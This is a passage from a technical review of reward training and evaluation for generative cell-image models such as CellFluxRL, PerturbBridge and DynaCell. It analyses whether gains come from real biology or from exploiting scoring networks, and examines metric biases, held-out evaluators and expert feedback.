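If each reward independently had an even chance of rising or falling, all four would improve for 6.3% of pictures. Training on CLIP barely exceeds that rate. Training on HP, which predicts human preference well, worked about as well as training on the best weighted sum of all four rewards, so adding weak rewards to a strong one may help little. Human raters preferred the Pareto method's pictures to the weighted sum's 80% of the time, and to HP's 61% of the time. Part of this advantage may arise because the method also drops unreliable rewards during training when an AI model detects signs of collapse.

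Counting the images that improve on every reward would be useful for cells, because average scores can hide images that got worse. Wu and colleagues could do this by giving CellFlux and CellFluxRL the same control images and drugs. But Pareto training would not preserve variation among cells, because a cell with exactly the average size, count and roundness gets the maximum on all five squared-deviation rewards. It therefore dominates every less typical cell with the same MoA probability and containment.

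### Adding real images or a reward for the whole group

Real images can also be used to restrain the model. Zhang and colleagues kept the model's original training loss on real pictures alongside the rewards. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes a related method, DDRL, which penalizes the model's distance from real data instead of from the starting model. The penalty grows when the model stops producing something the data contain. CellFluxRL could use a simple version of this approach by continuing to train on real images of treated cells.

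Zhang and colleagues also computed their skin-tone reward on groups of 16 pictures, by comparing the share in each category with an even split. A reward for cells could use the real proportions instead, such as 5% dividing cells. Small groups make this harder than it looks. If the penalty is the squared difference between the share in the group and the real share $q$, and the model draws $n$ cells independently with probability $p$ of division, the expected penalty is

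$$(p-q)^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}.$$

The last term comes from chance variation between groups, and it shrinks as dividing cells become rarer. For $q = 0.05$ and groups of 16, the penalty is lowest at $p = 0.02$, so training would remove more than half of the dividing cells from a model that had the right number. With groups of 10 or fewer, the penalty is lowest when the model draws no dividing cells. Subtracting $s(1-s)/(n-1)$ from each group's penalty, where $s$ is the share of dividing cells in that group, cancels the chance term on average, so the expected penalty is lowest at 5% again.

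## Checks by evaluators that took no part in training

Most of the evidence that CellFluxRL's images improved comes from the same seven scorers used to train it. A held-out evaluator, one not used in training or selection, can show how much of the gain is specific to those scorers.

Suppose reward training raises a classifier's average probability for the intended drug by 0.10, with 0.04 coming from a more accurate drug effect and 0.06 from pixel patterns that raise only this classifier's probability. A different classifier that is equally sensitive to the drug effect would show a gain of 0.04. If it showed no gain, the model would probably have learned to exploit the training classifier. The new classifier might also be too weak to detect a real improvement, which its accuracy on real images would reveal. But if half of the 0.06 came from staining that both classifiers associate with the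 drug, the new classifier would show a gain of 0.07, of which 0.03 would not reflect a more accurate drug effect.

### CellFluxRL under other classifiers

CellFluxRL tested two of the seven rewards this way. For MoA, it used two new classifiers, one trained on features from CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with captions, and the other on features from DINO, the family of networks that includes DINOv2. For containment, it replaced the segmentation program Cellpose with StarDist.

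| Evaluator | CellFlux | CellFluxRL | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoA probability, Inception-v3 (used in training) | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| MoA probability, CLIP | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.07 |
| MoA probability, DINO | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| Containment, Cellpose (used in training) | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.08 |
| Containment, StarDist | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.07 |

Most of the gain carries over to the new evaluators, so CellFluxRL did not simply learn patterns that raise one network's scores. The MoA gains are not strictly comparable, because some classifiers make more confident predictions than others. They close 11% of the gap between CellFlux's score and 1 for Inception-v3, 13% for CLIP and 9% for DINO. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the standard error of a difference between two average probabilities is at most 0.01 with the 5,120 images of the standard BBBC021 test.

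The containment result is the more convincing of the two, because a nucleus is either inside the cytoplasm or not, and StarDist doesn't use the drug labels. However, StarDist is mainly a tool for outlining nuclei. If the check reused Cellpose's outlines of the cytoplasm, it tested only the nuclear half of the measurement.

### What the check leaves open

The new MoA classifiers appear to have learned from the same BBBC021 images and labels as the classifier used in training. They could therefore have learned the same batch effects, and a model that reproduced the staining of a drug's batch might score higher on all three.

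Classifiers that took no part in training would probably also give exaggerated images higher scores, as even an ideal classifier does, so agreement between classifiers is no evidence against exaggeration. The average scores for real images under CLIP and DINO would be more useful, because CellFluxRL's 0.52 and 0.40 could be above or below them.

The five rewards for sizes, counts and roundness accounted for 81% of the gain in CellFluxRL's total reward, and the team did not recheck any of them. StarDist's outlines of the nuclei would have been enough to recompute nucleus size, nucleus count and roundness.

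The team also did not recheck best-of-4 selection, which raised MoA probability by 0.22, compared with 0.08 for training. Selection is more vulnerable than training to a scoring tool's errors. The network can't learn a repeatable pattern from a random error on one image, but selection keeps the highest-scoring candidate even if its score is high only by chance. If the selecting and held-out classifiers' scores are roughly normally distributed, vary equally among the candidates and have a correlation of 0.5, the held-out classifier would show about half of the gain from selection, or 0.11. Scoring the selected images with the CLIP and DINO classifiers would give the actual figure.

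### A smaller gain over a stronger baseline

Yang and colleagues later compared CellFlux and CellFluxRL in their work on PerturbBridge. Three of them also worked on CellFluxRL, so this is not an outside check. They report an MoA accuracy of 66.2% for CellFluxRL, in line with the 66% in the CellFluxRL paper, but 64.9% for CellFlux, compared with 61% in that paper. The gain from reward training is 1.3 points in their results, down from 5 in the CellFluxRL paper.

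With 5,120 test images, each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so a gain of 1.3 points could be due to chance. Weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores of the classes in proportion to their size, rose more clearly, from 63.8% to 67.9%. It also counts images wrongly assigned to a class, so the classifier probably made fewer such errors in the common classes. Both results come from the released CellFlux classifier, apparently the same one that supplied the MoA reward, so neither is a check by a held-out evaluator.

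CellFlux has three different reported MoA accuracies on BBBC021, the highest being the 71.1% in *CellFlow*. Sampling settings may explain part of the spread. Yang and colleagues measured an FID of 25.6 for CellFlux with 20 network evaluations per image and 18.8 with 100. The CellFluxRL team measured 20.36 for the same model, so they may have used fewer than 100 evaluations or a different sampling method. If those settings also lowered the MoA accuracy, more careful sampling of the original model could have produced part of the improvement attributed to reward training.

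The weaker baseline would affect the held-out results too. In the CellFluxRL paper, average MoA probability rises almost linearly with accuracy, and an accuracy of 64.9% corresponds to a probability of about 0.32, not 0.26. The gain under the training classifier would then be only 0.02, and the gains under CLIP and DINO would presumably shrink too. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the classifiers in the two papers behave alike, but it makes the baseline a bigger source of doubt than the choice of held-out classifier.

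An earlier result depends on the baseline in the same way. *CellFlow* reports a 12% increase in MoA accuracy over existing methods, which matches the relative increase from IMPA's 63.7% to 71.1%. With CellFlux at 64.9% instead of 71.1%, the increase over IMPA would be 2%.

### Steering the sampler

Biological scores can also guide a model after training. *Steering Where to Diffuse* (CVPR 2026) introduces SimuSDB, which applies phenotypic constraints while it generates an image. The model follows a random path from a control image to a treated one. According to Yang and colleagues, the program considers several candidates for the next step and chooses among them using a score that favours images that satisfy the constraints.

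*Steering Where to Diffuse* treats this as an optimal control problem. The standard version of the problem is to reach a low final cost while disturbing the original random paths as little as possible, as measured by KL divergence. Its solution has the same form as the optimum under a KL penalty, with the negative cost as the reward. If SimuSDB follows the standard version, a cost that is lowest for average cells would narrow the population just as the equivalent reward would. The network itself does not change, so a user could drop a bad constraint without retraining.

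SimuSDB's published FID is 16.5 on BBBC021 and 8.7 on JUMP, slightly better than CellFlux's on both. Its developers had not released their code, so Yang and colleagues could compare only its published FID and KID, and left it out of their tests of drug effects.

### Adding biology to the original training

PerturbBridge uses biological information while the generator is still learning from real images. Like CellFlux, it trains on blends of a control image and a real treated image from the same batch. It adds noise to the blend, which peaks halfway between the two images and falls to zero at both ends. The network predicts the treated image instead of a velocity, so every training step produces an image on which other losses can be computed.

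That image passes through Inception-v3, whose parameters stay fixed, and two biological losses are computed from the resulting 2,048 features. Inception-v3 provides gradients, so the method needs no reinforcement learning.

One loss compares the mean and variance of each feature with those of real cells given the same drug. This gives the right target in principle, but Yang and colleagues compute it on groups of only eight cells, and chance variation in such small groups biases it. Take a normally distributed feature with a real variance of 1, and a generator with the correct mean and a variance of $V$. If all eight cells count equally, the expected loss is

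$$\frac{V}{8} + \frac12\left(\frac{63}{64}V^2 - \frac74 V + 1\right).$$

The first term arises because the average of eight cells varies by chance, and varies less when the cells are more alike. The expected loss is lowest at $V \approx 0.76$, so even this population-level loss favours about a quarter less variance than real cells have. It favours a larger proportional reduction for features with a smaller real variance, and no variation at all for those with a real variance below 1/7. The loss has a weight of only 0.1 beside the ordinary pixel loss, so its effect on the finished model may be much smaller.

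The other loss concerns the MoA. For each of the 26 training drugs, the team averaged the features of real treated cells into a prototype. The program measures the similarity between the generated image and every prototype, and converts the similarities into probabilities $q_j$ that sum to 1. For a set $P$ of prototypes that share the requested MoA, the loss is

$$\ell = -\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{j\in P}\log q_j.$$

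This loss pushes images towards the right class, but also towards the middle of that class. For example, the training set has four microtubule destabilisers. If an image has a probability of 0.20 for each of their prototypes, the loss is 1.61. If it has 0.77 for colchicine and 0.01 for each of the other three, the class total is still 0.80, but the loss is 3.52. An image that shows exactly the effect of colchicine can therefore have a higher loss than one that shows a generic destabiliser. The mean-and-variance loss counteracts this because it has a separate target for each drug. MoA accuracy cannot show whether it succeeds, since all four drugs have the same label.

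Both losses are off for the first 40% of training, and then their weights rise gradually. The pixel loss on real treated cells continues throughout, whereas CellFluxRL's reward training dropped it.

### Gains under other features

Yang and colleagues then measured MoA accuracy with classifiers built on CellProfiler measurements and on DINOv2 features, neither of which they had used in the biological losses. The CellProfiler test is particularly useful because pixel patterns that fool one neural network often fool others, but are less likely to change the measured shape of a nucleus convincingly. The team started with 2,106 measurements of the central cell, including shape, brightness and texture. When segmentation failed, they kept the image and replaced the missing measurements with typical values from the training data, so a model could not gain by producing cells that the software failed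 to outline.

They also separated the effect of the biological losses from that of the new generator. "Bridge only" in the table is PerturbBridge without the losses, and "CellFlux with losses" applies matching losses to images reconstructed from CellFlux's velocities.

| Score on BBBC021 | CellFlux | CellFlux with losses | Bridge only | PerturbBridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoA accuracy, Inception-v3 | 64.9% | 66.3% | 67.7% | 72.4% |
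| MoA accuracy, CellProfiler | 72.2% | 73.3% | 73.1% | 77.8% |
| MoA accuracy, DINOv2 | 67.4% | 69.8% | 70.6% | 74.9% |
| MoA accuracy, unseen compounds, Inception-v3 | 43.2% | 44.7% | 50.7% | 59.0% |
| FID (lower is better) | 18.8 | 18.4 | 17.3 | 16.4 |
| DINOv2 distance (lower is better) | 207.2 | 206.0 | 165.7 | 173.8 |

PerturbBridge's accuracy is 7.5 points higher than CellFlux's with both Inception-v3 and DINOv2, and 5.7 points higher (before rounding) with CellProfiler. There is little sign that the model exploited Inception-v3, and the gains are much larger than the standard deviation between training runs, which was 0.35 points. All three accuracies remain below those of real images, the level above which a higher score would be suspicious.

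The held-out features still leave some shared sources of error. The classifiers learned from the same treated training images and labels that supplied the loss targets, so batch effects could have contributed to the results. The CellProfiler and DINOv2 tests would have been a stricter check than the CLIP and DINO classifiers alone, but Yang and colleagues did not run them on CellFluxRL.

The biological losses improve the new generator, the bridge, much more than they improve CellFlux. With CellProfiler features, they add 1.1 points to CellFlux and 4.7 to the bridge. On unseen compounds, they add 1.5 and 8.3 points, respectively. One possible reason is that an image reconstructed from CellFlux's velocity early in the path poorly predicts the final image, because a small velocity error grows over the rest of the path. The bridge also differs from CellFlux in its noise, prediction target and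 sampling method, and the table does not show which difference matters most.

With the Inception-v3 classifier, CellFlux with losses reaches 66.3% MoA accuracy and CellFluxRL reaches 66.2%. The two add biology to CellFlux in quite different ways, but both score below the bridge without any biological losses, which reaches 67.7%. For MoA accuracy at least, a better generator seems to have helped more than either addition.

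On JUMP, most of the benefit came from the losses. Hit@10 for retrieving the exact perturbation was 10.38% for CellFlux, 10.42% for the bridge alone and 12.15% for PerturbBridge.

### Whether biology and image similarity conflict

CellFluxRL's biological scores rose while its FID worsened from 20.4 to 24.0. PerturbBridge improved on CellFlux in both biological scores and FID, which fell from 18.8 to 16.4. It also needed 20 network evaluations per image, compared with 100 for CellFlux.

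The fall in FID is weaker evidence than it looks, because one of PerturbBridge's losses directly matches the means and variances of the Inception-v3 features that FID uses. This makes FID close to a training target. The generator alone accounts for 1.5 points of the 2.4-point fall, and the biological losses account for the other 0.9.

The biological losses worsened the DINOv2 distance on BBBC021 from 165.7 to 173.8. Exploitation would produce this pattern of improvement under the training encoder and decline under another. But the DINOv2 distance varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 6.9, so the decline may be due to chance. On the other two datasets, adding the losses barely changed FID (8.2 to 8.3 on JUMP and 27.0 to 26.7 on AllenCell) but lowered the DINOv2 distance from 139.1 to 108.8 on JUMP and from 171.0 to 146.3 on AllenCell. Together, the results on the three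 datasets make it hard to argue that the losses merely fitted Inception-v3.

Biological validity and image similarity need not conflict, at least for models this far from real images. PerturbBridge's FID on BBBC021 is still more than four times the score Jones and colleagues measured for real data, which leaves a lot of room to improve both. In principle, the two should not conflict in a perfect model either, since a model that reproduced the real population would match real images on every score. They conflict when a reward is highest for a different population, as CellFluxRL's size and count rewards are for a population of identical average cells.

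CellFlux with losses and CellFluxRL offer the closest comparison. Their MoA accuracies are nearly equal, but FID fell slightly for CellFlux with losses (18.8 to 18.4) and rose by 3.7 points for CellFluxRL. The difference could come from the size and count rewards, or from CellFluxRL no longer training on real images. It does not make the biological losses better overall, because CellFluxRL clearly improved the containment of nuclei within cells, which Yang and colleagues did not measure for PerturbBridge.

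### A comparison from gene expression

PerturbCellRL, from June 2026, applies CellFluxRL's training algorithm to gene-expression profiles, which record how active each gene is in a cell. Wu and colleagues started from scDFM, a flow-matching model for such profiles, and trained it on four equally weighted rewards. Two measure how closely a generated profile resembles the most similar real cells under the same perturbation. A third compares the ranking of the most affected genes, and the fourth checks whether known signalling pathways change in the expected direction.

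The main held-out metric, the discrimination score, measures how well a predicted effect identifies the right perturbation among all those in the test. Wu and colleagues also kept two distances between whole populations out of training: the energy distance and maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the kind of distance KID is based on. The table gives population-level results for tests on single and double genetic perturbations and on drugs.

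| Test | Discrimination, scDFM | Discrimination, PerturbCellRL | MMD, scDFM | MMD, PerturbCellRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen single genes | 0.892 | 0.900 | 0.058 | 0.051 |
| Unseen pairs, genes also unseen | 0.912 | 0.923 | 0.046 | 0.041 |
| Unseen pairs of seen genes | 0.974 | 0.968 | 0.046 | 0.041 |
| Drugs | 0.878 | 0.878 | 0.046 | 0.037 |

The discrimination score rose in two tests, fell slightly in one and stayed the same in one. When computed on individual cells, it rose in both of the genetic settings that Wu and colleagues tracked during training. The score is related to the rewards, though, because both depend on closeness to real cells under the right perturbation. The population distances are more informative about lost variety, since they would tend to worsen if the generated cells became too uniform. MMD and the energy distance both improved in all four tests.

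The reward design may have helped. A profile scores well if it is close to a few real cells anywhere in the population, while CellFluxRL's size and count rewards penalise any distance from the class mean. An equivalent reward for images would let a generated dividing cell score well by resembling real dividing cells. But it would still favour crowded parts of the population, where close neighbours are easier to find.

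Wu and colleagues also generated eight candidates for each prediction and kept the one with the best pathway score. This method requires knowing which pathway the gene affects but, unlike CellFluxRL's selection by total reward, it doesn't require measured cells from the new perturbation. The average pathway score for single cells rose from 0.07 to 0.40, but because Wu and colleagues used the same score to select the profiles, the size of that gain is not evidence that the selected profiles are closer to real cells.

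## Comparison with measured cells and expert judgement

Unlike a drug screen, virtual staining lets researchers check a model's prediction for each cell. The model receives an image of unstained cells and predicts what a fluorescent stain would show, and a microscope can record the actual stain in the same cells. This task is easier than predicting a drug's effect, since the model is given an image of the cell whose stain it has to predict. But because the actual stain is known, researchers can use it to test the scores as well as the models.

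### Films of infected cells

*The DynaCell Evaluation Suite for Dynamic 3D Virtual Staining of Live Cells* (2026) provides a detailed test of this kind. The team simultaneously recorded unstained and fluorescent 3D images of the same living A549 cells, a human lung cancer line, over about 20 hours. Each film shows one of four structures: the nucleus, the outer membrane, the endoplasmic reticulum (ER) or the mitochondria. Some of the cells were infected with Zika or dengue virus, which rearrange all four structures. The test set has 144 fields of view with about 17,000 cells, all from wells that the team kept out of training. A second test set consists of human stem-cell images taken on a different microscope.

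DynaCell has three tiers of metrics. Pixel metrics compare the predicted and real stains point by point. Segmentation metrics compare the outlines that software draws on them, mainly with the Dice score, which for a predicted area $A$ and a real area $B$ is

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}.$$

The overlap score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. Phenotype metrics convert each cell to features and compare predicted cells with real ones, either in pairs or as whole populations. The population metrics are FID and KID, which use features from several networks, most of them trained on cell images.

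### Scores that prefer a failed prediction

Before comparing models, the team tested the metrics on obviously bad predictions. Some came from a network with random weights. Others came from FNet3D, an older model that the team trained on one cell type and applied to the other. FNet3D's images had the texture of a fluorescent stain, but the structures were in the wrong places. The table gives results for the nuclei of uninfected A549 cells.

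| Score | FNet3D trained on A549 | FNet3D trained on stem cells | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSIM (higher is better) | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Scale-invariant SSIM (higher is better) | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Pixel accuracy of the outlines (higher is better) | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Dice, nucleus by nucleus (higher is better) | 0.91 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| KID, DynaCLR features (lower is better) | 2.74 | 1.60 | 4.13 |
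| KID, CELL-DINO features (lower is better) | 21.5 | 30.4 | 54.1 |

The failed prediction scores better than the good one on structural similarity (SSIM), a standard measure that compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small patches. It also scores better on KID with features from DynaCLR, a network trained on videos of cells. These two versions of FNet3D are a real example of the pair described in Skalse and colleagues' definition of hackability, because replacing the good model with the failed one improves the score but makes the predictions worse.

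The scale-invariant version of SSIM avoids the mistake by first fitting the prediction's brightness to the real image with a straight line. If the two images are unrelated, the best-fitting line is almost flat, and the prediction turns into a nearly uniform grey. This probably explains why the failed model and the untrained network get the same 0.21. Pixel accuracy looks good for both because most of the image is background, so a program that finds no nuclei still labels 87% of the pixels correctly.

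Other feature sets had this problem too. The team tried 15 combinations of a feature extractor and a phenotype metric, and 14 scored a failed prediction at least as well as a successful one for two or more structures. Some of these errors appeared only in comparisons between the two test sets. But with all three DynaCLR metrics, they appeared in comparisons on the same images, for all four structures.

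The team kept five metrics, none of which ranked a failed prediction above a good one on the same images. That result is partly expected, since the team used these failures to choose the metrics, and a new kind of failure could still score well. One of the five, Spectral PCC, is a correlation that gives little weight to fine detail dominated by noise, which makes it less sensitive to the stain fading during filming. In one set of films, the brightness inside cells fell by 17.6%, and ordinary correlation fell by 5.6% while Spectral PCC fell by only 1.6%. Its known weakness is that it barely changes when a prediction is blurred. Blurring a prediction by four voxels (three-dimensional pixels) changed Spectral PCC by 1% of the gap between the best and worst models, whereas scale-invariant SSIM changed by about three times the gap between those models. A model trained on Spectral PCC alone could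 therefore lose fine detail with almost no drop in its score.

### The average stain and a sampled one

The main comparison covers three kinds of model. A regression model predicts one stain for each unstained image and learns by reducing its average error. An adversarial model also makes one prediction per image, but it trains against a second network that is trained to distinguish predicted stains from real ones. The generative model, CELL-Diff3D, uses flow matching from noise and can generate many different stains for the same unstained image. The results below are for uninfected A549 cells, with models trained on A549.

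| Structure | Dice, regression | Dice, adversarial | Dice, generative | KID, regression | KID, adversarial | KID, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 30.9 | 26.0 | 4.2 |
| Membrane | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 25.0 | 20.0 | 1.9 |
| ER | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 28.3 | 20.0 | 4.3 |
| Mitochondria | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 30.2 | 32.1 | 6.7 |

(KID uses CELL-DINO features.) The regression and adversarial models place the structures more accurately than the generative model does, except for the ER, where every model does badly. The generative model comes much closer to the real population of cells for all four structures.

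Part of this trade-off is unavoidable. An unstained image doesn't fully determine the stain, so a pixel's brightness has some variance $\sigma^2$ however good the model is. Predicting the average of all possible stains gives an expected squared error of $\sigma^2$. A perfect generative model instead draws one of the possible stains at random. Its draw and the real stain vary independently around the average, so its expected squared error is $2\sigma^2$, twice as high.

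Correlations behave similarly. If the unstained image determines 81% of the variance in the stain, the average of the possible stains has a correlation of 0.90 with the real one, and a stain drawn at random from them has a correlation of 0.81. For stem-cell nuclei, DynaCell reports a Spectral PCC of 0.90 for the regression model and 0.81 for the generative one. The exact match is partly luck, because Spectral PCC weights some frequencies more than others, but it suggests that the generative model's lower score is not evidence that it is worse.

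The team also obtained both kinds of prediction from one trained network. At $t=0$, the velocity that a flow-matching network learns is the average of $x_1 - x_0$, where $x_1$ is the stain and $x_0$ the starting noise. The noise carries no information about the stain, so adding $x_0$ to the velocity gives the average stain in a single step. For mitochondria in stem cells, this average had a Dice score of 0.44 and a KID of 27.7. Stains sampled from the same network in the usual way had a Dice score of 0.32 and a KID of 3.1. Because the network was the same, the differences in score came from the choice between averaging and sampling.

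CellFluxRL's size and count rewards also favour averages, but only for a few measurements instead of every pixel. They may be fine for counting nuclei, but they are a bad choice for studying how much cells differ in their response to a drug.

### The response to infection

DynaCell's comparison of infected and uninfected cells is its closest equivalent to a drug-response test. The team averaged the features of each group and took the difference, first with real stains and then with predicted ones. An error that affects both groups equally cancels out. The cosine between the two differences is 1 if the predicted change points in the same direction as the real one and 0 if the two are unrelated. The size ratio is the length of the predicted change divided by that of the real one.

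| Model | Cosine, dengue | Cosine, Zika | Size ratio, dengue | Size ratio, Zika |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Adversarial | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Generative | 0.40 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 1.04 |

The generative model is best on both measures, and its predicted direction was closer to the real one in 61–74% of 480 matched comparisons with each of the other models. But its cosine of 0.40 corresponds to an angle of about 66 degrees. The predicted change has almost exactly the right size, but only about 40% of it lies along the real change. A reward for response size would therefore be close to its maximum even though most of the change is in the wrong direction. Some of the disagreement must come from chance differences between limited samples of cells, and comparing two separate sets of real infected cells would show how much.

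The films also show that a classifier of cell states can work poorly at time points it wasn't trained on. The team trained simple classifiers to separate infected from uninfected cells in the real stains and measured their AUC, the probability that a random infected cell gets a higher score than a random uninfected one. The average AUC was 0.64 for cells at the time point used in training, but 0.52 for cells 18 hours earlier or later, where chance is 0.5. BBBC021 shows cells only after 24 hours of treatment, so an MoA classifier trained on it may be useless as a reward for images of a drug's earlier effects.

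The generative model does worst on consistency over time. On one film with a frame every ten minutes, its successive predictions had an average correlation of 0.52–0.77, depending on the structure, compared with 0.89–0.97 for the other two models. It makes a new random choice for every frame, so details that would be stable in a living cell flicker. No score computed on single images would detect this flicker, because each frame could look realistic by itself.

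### Whether generated stains keep the useful information

*MONET* (Peysakhovich, Berman and colleagues, 2025) reduces this flicker by giving the model its own first frame as a reference for all later ones. MONET is a generative model with 250 million parameters, trained on more than eight million images to predict the five Cell Painting channels from an unstained image.

MONET's developers argue that there is no single correct stain to compare with, since the result depends on choices such as how long the dye stays on the cells and how bright the lamp is. FID improved as they made the model larger, but they also tested whether the stains were still useful. They took about 10,000 images of wells treated with 90 compounds, which have 47 mechanisms of action, and trained one classifier on the real stains and another on MONET's stains of the same wells. On average, the classifier trained on MONET's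 stains reached about 90% of the AUC of the one trained on real stains.

That figure overstates how much information survived, because an AUC of 0.5 requires none. If the real stains had an AUC of 0.80, 90% of it would be 0.72, which is 73% of the advantage over chance. The results also varied between mechanisms. Kinesin inhibitors, which probably damage the cell's skeleton, were easy to recognise, while drugs that act on methyltransferases have less obvious effects on a cell's appearance. There were fewer than two compounds per mechanism on average, so recognising a mechanism is often close to recognising a particular compound.

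MONET's test would be unreliable for a model like CellFlux. MONET's only input is images of unstained cells, so any information about the drug in its output must come from the cells. CellFlux is also given the drug's name. If it drew a small dot in a different place for each drug, a classifier trained on its images would learn to identify the drug from the dot and reach an AUC of 1. The usual MoA test avoids this problem by training the classifier on real images, where such dots would not indicate the drug.

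Measuring individual cells is another way to check what a virtual stain preserves. Tonks, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Can virtual staining for high-throughput screening generalize?*, outlined cells with Cellpose and used CellProfiler to compute 209 features for each. They selected the twenty most informative features, compared each virtually stained cell with its real stain, and divided each feature's average error by its standard deviation among real cells. According to the DynaCell team, models trained on untreated cells also worked on cells exposed to toxic compounds, but their success on new cell types varied by type. The CellProfiler features revealed failures that did not show up in the scores for pixels or for whole outlined objects.

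For a normally distributed feature, predicting the average value for every cell gives an error of 0.80 on this measure. Predicting the value of another real cell chosen at random gives 1.13, even though the distribution of predicted values then matches the real one exactly. An error below 0.80 is therefore evidence that a model's predictions contain information about the individual cell. Above 0.80, a smaller error may only mean that the predictions vary less.

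### A score that is best at the real variation

A proper scoring rule gives the best expected score when the predicted distribution is the true one, which removes the advantage of predicting averages. In *A Proper Scoring Rule for Virtual Staining*, Tonks, Hood and colleagues (2026) apply such a rule, information gain, to models that can generate many stains for one cell. Each generated stain gives a value for a feature such as nuclear area. Together these values form a predicted distribution, which information gain scores against the measured value.

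The logarithmic score is a simple proper rule. It is the logarithm of the probability density that the model gives to the value actually measured. Take a feature with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in real cells, and a model whose cells are normally distributed with the right mean and a standard deviation of $s$. Leaving out a constant, the expected score is

$$-\log s - \frac{1}{2s^2}.$$

The table compares it with the squared-deviation reward that CellFluxRL uses.

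| Spread of generated cells | Squared-deviation reward | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Half the real value | −0.25 | −1.31 |
| Equal to the real value | −1.00 | −0.50 |
| Twice the real value | −4.00 | −0.82 |

Unlike the squared-deviation reward, the logarithmic score is highest when generated cells vary as much as real ones. A model with too little variation scores poorly because it gives almost no probability to real cells with unusual values. The score also doesn't need matched cells, so a drug screen could estimate a density from many generated cells and average its logarithm over all real cells that received the drug. Estimating that density is hard for more than a few features at once, so the method would suit nuclear size and cell counts much better than whole images.

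### A pathologist's judgement as a reward

Experts can easily see some faults that are hard to write as a formula. *Aligning Synthetic Medical Images with Clinical Knowledge using Human Feedback* (Sun, Butte and colleagues, 2023) trained a diffusion model on 2,048 real images of bone marrow cells, 128 for each of 16 cell types. A pathologist then judged 3,936 of the model's synthetic images, marking an image as implausible if it broke any of seven criteria, including cell size, nucleus shape and cytoplasm colour. Only 38% of the images passed. The worst type was the basophil, a white blood cell, with 29 plausible images out of 214.

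Sun and colleagues trained a network to predict these judgements. They added real images with randomly assigned cell types, so that the network would also learn to reject a convincing cell of the wrong type. They then trained the generator further with a loss that, if $r$ is the predicted plausibility of an image $x$ given as cell type $c$, can be written as

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{synthetic}}\big[r(x,c)\log p_\theta(x\mid c)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\big[\log p_\theta(x\mid c)\big].$$

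The loss makes plausible synthetic images more likely while continuing to train on real ones. (The published formula uses the predicted label directly, and that label is 1 for an implausible image, so taken literally it would reward the bad images. The results suggest that the code had it the right way round.)

This is much gentler than reinforcement learning. If $p_0$ is the distribution of the synthetic images, the model that minimises the loss is

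$$p^*(x) \propto r(x)\,p_0(x) + \beta\,p_{\text{real}}(x).$$

The reward multiplies an image's probability directly instead of appearing in an exponent, as it does under a KL penalty. If the reward matched the pathologist's labels exactly and the real images were left out, a plausible image could become at most 1/0.38, or about 2.7, times as common. No single high-scoring image could dominate, and two equally plausible images would keep their relative frequencies. Because the set of weighted images is fixed, the model also cannot search for new ones that score highly without being plausible.

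In the final evaluation, an expert judged 400 images from the model before feedback and 400 from the model after it. The share judged plausible rose from 21% to 75% overall, and from 16% to 100% for basophils. Sun and colleagues also compared this feedback with automatic feedback from a cell-type classifier, and tested how well new classifiers trained on each set of synthetic images recognised real cells.

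| Training images | Precision | Recall | Coverage | F1 on real cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, no feedback | 68.1% | 52.0% | 57.0% | 60.3% |
| Synthetic, automatic feedback | 74.8% | 43.9% | 61.3% | 63.5% |
| Synthetic, pathologist feedback | 81.0% | 56.7% | 84.6% | 75.8% |
| Real | – | – | – | 79.0% |

Precision is the share of synthetic images that fall within the range of real ones, and recall is the share of real images that fall within the range of synthetic ones. Automatic feedback raised precision but lowered recall by 8 points, as expected from a classifier that favours cells far from the other classes. Pathologist feedback raised both. The last column is the best evidence that the images improved, because it depends on real cells rather than on opinions of the synthetic ones. On this measure, pathologist feedback closed 83% of the gap to real training images. Even a tenth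 of the labels, about 390, made a large difference.

The expert scores are less reliable. The 38% from the feedback round and the 21% from the final evaluation are both scores for the model before feedback. Chance cannot explain the difference, since the standard error of the second score is about 2 points. For myeloid blasts, an early type of white blood cell, the share judged plausible was 54% in one round and 20% in the other. Either one pathologist became stricter or two pathologists applied different standards. Such a change in judging cannot explain the improvement to 75% after feedback, which is about twice even the higher pre-feedback score, but it could easily explain a smaller improvement. Including real images in the evaluation, without telling the expert which they were, would also have given an expert score for real data.

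### Differences that experts cannot see

Pathologists have agreed on criteria for bone marrow cells, but many drug effects have no such criteria. The curators of BBBC021 could identify only half of its modes of action by eye. Lamiable and colleagues deliberately studied differences that people cannot see.

One experiment used 200 blood slides on which microscopists had found no malaria parasites, but a sensitive genetic test detected the infection in half of them. A simple neural network distinguished the slides that tested positive from those that tested negative with 74% accuracy. Another experiment compared nerve cells carrying a mutation that causes Parkinson's disease with cells in which the mutation had been corrected. The images looked the same to a person, but a network correctly classified 63% of single images, and every well when it combined the images from that well.

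Those last two figures are compatible. If errors were independent, a majority vote over 101 images, each with a 63% chance of being classified correctly, would be correct more than 99% of the time. But averaging would also make a difference in staining between wells clearer.

An expert's approval can therefore confirm that a cell is possible without confirming that it shows the drug's effect. An expert judging generated nerve cells would presumably accept healthy cells labelled as mutant as readily as correct ones. A reward learned from those judgements would give a model no reason to draw the mutation's effect. The problem is similar at low doses, where people could not see the effects of most treatments that Lamiable and colleagues studied, but a network could detect them.

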